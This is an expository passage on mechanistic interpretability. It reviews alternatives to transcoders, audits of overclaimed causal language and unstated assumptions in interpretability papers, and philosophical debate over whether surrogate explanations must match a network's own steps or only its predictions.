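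*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, replaces an MLP with a set of small matrices instead of a transcoder. Only a few of the matrices are active on any input. An active matrix can turn different inputs into different outputs, while an active transcoder feature always adds the same vector, scaled up or down. The new surrogate should therefore need fewer special cases like the "lookup" features that transcoders learned for addition.

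In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. The transcoders' match also seemed to get worse as they grew, while the mixtures' match was more stable. Part of the mixtures' advantage is built in, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, whereas one active matrix may cover hundreds. Equal numbers of active units therefore do not mean equally simple explanations, and the team could not interpret everything the matrices did.

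Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trace the problem to the transcoder's different architecture. A transcoder is wider than the MLP it replaces and uses different units, so it can perform computations that the MLP could not. They avoid this by splitting the model's own weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the originals. Training identifies which pieces matter for each input. The output should stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

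This requirement discourages lookup tables, because a piece that existed only to produce the right answer for one input would spoil the answers for others if left switched on. In a four-layer language model, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when there was room for eight times as many. But in per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same model, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

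The method does not yet guarantee the right steps. Pieces that it classes as unimportant can still change the output drastically in certain combinations. A search for such combinations produced a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 rounds and 40.2 after 320. Two runs of the method also agreed less closely than two runs of ordinary transcoders, with average similarities of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for CLTs. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have only one correct set of pieces, and they consider faithfulness to its mechanism more important than agreement between runs.

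## An audit of published claims and the dispute over what an explanation must match

Researchers can test a surrogate carefully and still overstate what the test showed. Two groups have tried to count how often this happens in published papers. Their counts depend on what an author claims by using words like "encodes" and "the circuit". Researchers also disagree about what an explanation of a network has to match.

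### Comparing the wording with the method

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of networks. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted the claims with some human oversight and rated each one twice on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). One rating is for the highest level that the paper's method can establish, and the other is for the level that its wording implies. The difference is the gap score:

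gap = max(0, claim level − method level)

A probe measures only association, so it is a level 1 method. Ablation, activation patching and steering are level 2, and tests such as causal scrubbing and proofs of uniqueness are level 3. The wording of a claim also has a level. "Correlates with" is level 1, "causally affects" is level 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are level 3. A paper that trains a probe and concludes that the model encodes a concept has a gap of 3 − 1 = 2. A paper that finds some heads by patching and calls them "the circuit" has a gap of 1.

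Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 76 had a gap of one level and 23 had a gap of two, so 53.5% had some gap. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not seem to be the reason. Circuit discovery papers had the highest average rate (64% across 16 papers) and applied papers had the lowest (35% across seven), though both groups were small.

A gap does not mean that a claim is false. One paper used to calibrate the ratings was given a gap for describing an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, though several other groups have replicated its findings. Hedging didn't lower a rating, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues wanted to measure what a hurried reader or a policymaker might take from a sentence. They ask people not to cite the result as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. When they excused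 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the gap rate fell to 47.0%.

### Where the raters disagreed

Seven language models then rated the same claims with identical instructions. The share of claims in which they found a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found a gap in 41.9% of claims. That was nearly 12 percentage points lower than in the original session, where it had search tools and human oversight.

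Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had decided beforehand that a value above 0.6 would count as substantial. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for both the level of the claim and the gap. For just under half of the claims, all seven models gave the same answer about whether a gap existed. The models' average ratings ranged from 1.62 to 1.78 for the methods and from 2.12 to 2.56 for the claims. Their ratings therefore agreed more closely on what researchers had done than on what the researchers' words meant.

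"About half" is therefore a rough estimate. It is safer to conclude that every rater found a gap in at least a third of the claims. Even that could be wrong if the models make the same mistakes, since they were trained on overlapping text that includes interpretability papers. People adjudicated only about 25 of the claims.

The rating rules also conflict with the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors in the same paper. The codebook puts "encodes" at level 3, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore has a gap of two under the codebook and none under the checklist. The codebook also puts interchange interventions at level 2, while the checklist puts them at level 3.

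"Represents" causes similar trouble. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions from the philosopher Harding. Activations represent a property, such as a request being harmful, if:

- they carry information about it, so that a probe can detect it;
- the network uses this information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task;
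- they can misrepresent it, so that copying the information into an unrelated prompt makes the network mistake a harmless request for a harmful one.

Researchers can check all three with probes and interventions. Under this definition, researchers who did so could write "represents" without overclaiming, but their paper would still have a gap of one under Joshi and colleagues' codebook. Authors can avoid this problem by defining the word.

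### Unstated assumptions

The other audit looked for missing assumptions rather than strong wording. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, start from a custom in econometrics, where researchers who make a causal claim state the assumptions that connect it to their data. Interpretability methods need such assumptions too. For example, anyone who concludes from activation patching that a behaviour normally runs through certain heads has to assume that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is usually dormant.

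One person coded ten well-known papers. None had a section listing its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining what would have to be true for the score to support it, and three more did this in part. The other two papers were about how such tests fail. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate rates across the whole field.

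They then had two people code 30 papers. The coders again found no paper with a dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how their disagreements are settled. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract seldom shows whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so the count of zero is very weak evidence that the papers lack one.

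Lin and Liu's verdict on the original indirect object paper is also too harsh. Wang and colleagues didn't list their assumptions, but they tested one of the most important by checking whether their circuit was complete. They reported that it failed this test, and they found the backup name movers while checking for heads they had missed. Yet Lin and Liu record no test in the paper that could have counted against its claims, and they write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes.

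A better argument for disclosure comes from an unstated assumption that later failed. Much work with sparse autoencoders treated features as a network's basic units. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. They also found that features could be split into combinations of other features. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known which conclusions to reconsider.

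### Checklists and a claim rewritten

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether it claims a cause or an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. Number its assumptions and give the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, report a test, show how the conclusion changes if the assumption is wrong, or say what finding would count against it.
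5. Discuss what remains of the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask authors which alternative explanations they have not ruled out, which choices they varied to test robustness, and which models and inputs the claim covers. Lan and colleagues' guidelines are mostly about experiments, and auditors using them check that researchers ran their method on null baselines, sampled the data at random instead of picking favourable examples, and reported the cases that went badly.

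Medicine has gone further than checklists with GRADE, a framework that clinicians and methodologists developed to rate the certainty of evidence. Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for interpretability, but they do not want fixed rules yet because the field has not settled what good practice is. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, and develop guidelines from what proves useful. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu similarly worry about boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

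It is easier to see what the rules ask for by applying them to a sentence. An abstract about the indirect object task might say:

> The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects consists of 26 attention heads.

The original evidence supports something more like this:

In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads affect which of two names the model prefers on sentences from 15 templates. These heads recover 87% of the average logit difference between the names when every MLP is left intact and the other heads are fixed at their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The set is incomplete, because removing some groups of heads from it has a very different effect from removing them from the full network. Other sets of heads may score equally well.

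The new version drops "the" and "uses", and replaces "identify indirect objects" with what the experiment measured, a preference between two names. It keeps a causal verb, "affect", because the interventions justify it. The new version is longer, but authors can reasonably call these heads "the indirect object circuit" for the rest of the paper, as long as they have told the reader that this is only a name.

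### Matching the network's own steps

Disclosure rules get authors to say what they tested, but they don't settle what a good surrogate should be tested for. There are at least four positions on that question.

Olah wants surrogates to share the network's mechanism, and explains why this became urgent when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a network's activations contain. Olah argues that if its features are readable and account for the activations, it may be an awkward description but will not mislead anyone. A transcoder describes a computation, and an incorrect description can lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Olah's claim about autoencoders is generous, since some of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders reconstructed artificial data well while missing most of the features that generated it.

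Olah treats simplicity as a separate and lesser concern. If a surrogate has the right mechanism but uses a hundred features where a few would do, it is harder to understand, but what one learns from it is true. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and low-confidence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give this position a philosophical basis. They hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on the things it has learned to represent. They call this the "ur-explanation" and consider other explanations faithful to the extent that they match it. They also require explanations to be *ontic*, meaning that the entities in them exist in the network. An *epistemic* explanation can instead use convenient fictions that help people predict or understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place such explanations outside mechanistic interpretability,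 though they don't call them useless.

Their formal definition is weaker than this aim. It compares the activations the explanation implies with the network's activations at each layer, over a chosen set of inputs. The cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step in the Boolean network would pass, because it reproduced every layer's values on the binary inputs. To exclude it, the definition would also have to cover how each layer's values depend on the previous layer's.

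Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has only one ur-explanation. Even if they are right, researchers may be unable to tell which explanation that is. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, two different algorithms both passed every interchange intervention.

### Predicting what the network does

One commenter on the cross-layer transcoder work took a different view, caring about unfaithfulness only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions about what the network does on unfamiliar inputs. Another pointed out that a single layer could do the whole Boolean task, and asked whether it mattered that the transcoder used one step instead of two. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to teach us how the original model solved the task, so perfect reconstruction is not enough.

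The Boolean network is a poor example for settling this argument. Lange assumed that a one-step transcoder could reconstruct the network perfectly on every input, but no finite one-step transcoder matches it on non-binary inputs. If the claim covers those inputs, even someone who cares only about predictions has a reason to reject the transcoder.

The toy network with two interchangeable nodes, A and B, clearly distinguishes the two views. It has only two possible inputs, so the circuit with A alone cannot fail on unfamiliar ones. That circuit is perfect if only outputs matter, but wrong if the steps matter, because it omits B.

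But the circuit's predictions fail if an engineer deletes A to make the network smaller. Developers often compress, edit and retrain networks, so predictions about altered networks have practical value. Testing these predictions requires intervening on the network's internals, so anyone who expects a surrogate to make them will run much the same tests as someone who wants its steps to match the network's. Such tests would also distinguish the two ways to multiply in Lange's example, since repeated addition and long multiplication produce different intermediate values.

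So much of this dispute is about which predictions an explanation must get right. It may also involve differences that no input or intervention could reveal, such as two ways of naming the values of the same neuron. A researcher would probably lose nothing by ignoring those.

### Answering the questions someone has

Pragmatists would choose the predictions according to the explanation's purpose. Joshi and colleagues describe a version of this view from Nanda and colleagues, who recommend picking a proxy task on which success would mean progress towards the real goal, and judging methods by their results on that task. For example, someone who wants to catch harmful requests would judge an autoencoder by how many it helps to catch in a trial, and give little weight to its reconstruction error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly defines a surrogate in a way that makes the quality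 of an explanation depend on a stated set of questions.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the goal. They mention probes built on autoencoder features, which did worse when the data changed. A pragmatist can answer that researchers need a better proxy with more varied data. That works only when researchers can sample the conditions they care about. If nobody can reproduce those conditions beforehand, the pragmatist also needs some evidence about mechanism.

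Different purposes also need different amounts of detail. Suppose that honesty and formality vary together in a model's activations, and that a surrogate finds the plane containing both but not the direction of each. This may be enough to steer the model towards text that is both honest and formal, but it is not enough to change one without the other. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a model's knowledge needs each individual one. They leave the weakest requirement that works to be determined by experiment.

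The two sides disagree less about precision than they appear to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. They endorse Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. In their view, an explanation must always match the network's mechanism, but its purpose determines how closely. A safety guarantee, for example, needs a closer match than a rough attempt at steering.

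### False in detail but useful

Scientists often rely on models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact, although they do. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so leaving them out shows more clearly what matters. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an idealisation.

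Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses the philosopher Fleisher's argument that some explanations of machine-learning models are idealisations too. Fleisher defends LIME, a method that fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around a single input. Critics object that the formula computes something quite different from the model and sometimes gives different answers, so it can only rationalise a decision. Fleisher replies that accepted scientific models have the same faults and still provide understanding. LIME leaves out most of the model to show which features made the difference to one decision.

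Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also defends simple surrogates, but denies that they are valuable because they isolate the factors that make the difference. Páez is concerned with decision trees and short lists of rules that help non-experts, such as a tree extracted from a complex model that predicts the risk of diabetes. Páez points out that the usual methods can produce many equally accurate trees that use different features, so the trees cannot all have isolated those factors.

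Páez treats understanding as an ability. A patient understands the diabetes model if they can correctly say how its prediction would change with, for example, less smoking. The surrogate tree therefore has to approximate the model reasonably well, and user studies have to show that people can reason with it, but it doesn't have to resemble the model's internals. Páez accepts that developers who want to intervene on the algorithm itself need other tools, and most surrogates in circuit research are for people with that aim.

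Páez's argument from multiple surrogates is also weaker for circuits. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B do equally well because each omits something. There is still a fact for a circuit to get right, and researchers can check by intervening on the network.

### When an idealisation deceives

If some false explanations are acceptable, we need a way to recognise those that aren't. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the Dutch health institute later removed the assumption. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone cannot be what makes the nitrogen model unacceptable.

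Sullivan's test of an explanation has four stages. Researchers first say what the explanation is for, and then justify their kind of simplification for that purpose. Next, they turn the values behind it into a rule that an experiment can check. Finally, they find out whether the explanation's audience understands its limits. An explanation can fail at any stage, or because the stages do not fit together.

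For simplifications that claim to keep only what makes a difference, Sullivan considers three possible rules:

- *Map*: the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input.
- *Elimination*: removing any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the model's output unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Map does not test reasons, since a surrogate can give the right outputs while relying on the wrong features. Elimination tests the reasons, but it has to be checked separately for each decision. Prob is more lenient, which may suit someone looking for bugs but not someone who wants the actual reason for one decision.

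Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, both popular methods for scoring features, fail as idealisations of this kind. In one comparison, the best method of this type agreed with the model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid the most important feature.

Sullivan wrote about methods like these, not circuits, but the same rules apply. Knocking out every head outside the indirect object circuit is a case of elimination. With mean ablation, the preferred name stays the same often enough to meet a 95% probability threshold for this one knockout, but most of the network's wrong answers change. The circuit can therefore serve as an idealised account of how GPT-2 small gets these sentences right. It would be misleading as an account of the network's mistakes because it leaves out the influence of the object word.

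### Different verdicts on the same surrogate

These standards often disagree about a particular surrogate:

| Surrogate | Same steps as the network? | Same outputs? | A use it suits | When it would deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with A alone | No, it omits B | Yes | Predicting the unaltered network | As the network's only route |
| Boolean cross-layer transcoder | No, it skips a step | On the 16 binary inputs | Looking up answers for those inputs | As an account of the order of the steps |
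| Indirect object circuit | In part | On most right answers and few wrong ones | Finding heads that affect the choice of name | As an account of the errors |
| Decision tree for diabetes risk | No | Roughly | Helping patients reason about their score | As the model's own procedure |

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, describes another such case. Gao and colleagues had trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to find circuits that explain performance on narrow tasks. The post replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's own computation. The replication is encouraging for someone who wants a small, readable mechanism that can do the task, but the circuits may be the wrong object to study for someone who wants to know how the full model does it.

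A compact proof provides some evidence under most of these standards, because it both tests an explanation and guarantees the network's accuracy. Most other evidence is relevant to fewer standards, and people with different standards would run different experiments on the same case.

For Gemma's completion of the MIT licence with "sell", the per-layer graph included general grammar and the cross-layer graph did not. A pragmatist who wants to know whether Gemma reproduces the licence word for word can find out by running the model, and needs neither graph. Someone who judges explanations by their predictions would write altered versions of the licence, use each graph to predict the next word before running the model, and see which graph is right more often.

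Someone who wants an explanation to match the network's own steps would block the grammatical computation in Gemma itself. If "sell" became much less likely, the cross-layer graph would fail on nearly every standard, because it omits a step that affects the answer. If the probability didn't change, a defender of idealisation could say that omitting the grammar was correct because it made no difference to this prediction. By Olah's standard, the omission would still be an error if the network carries out that step.
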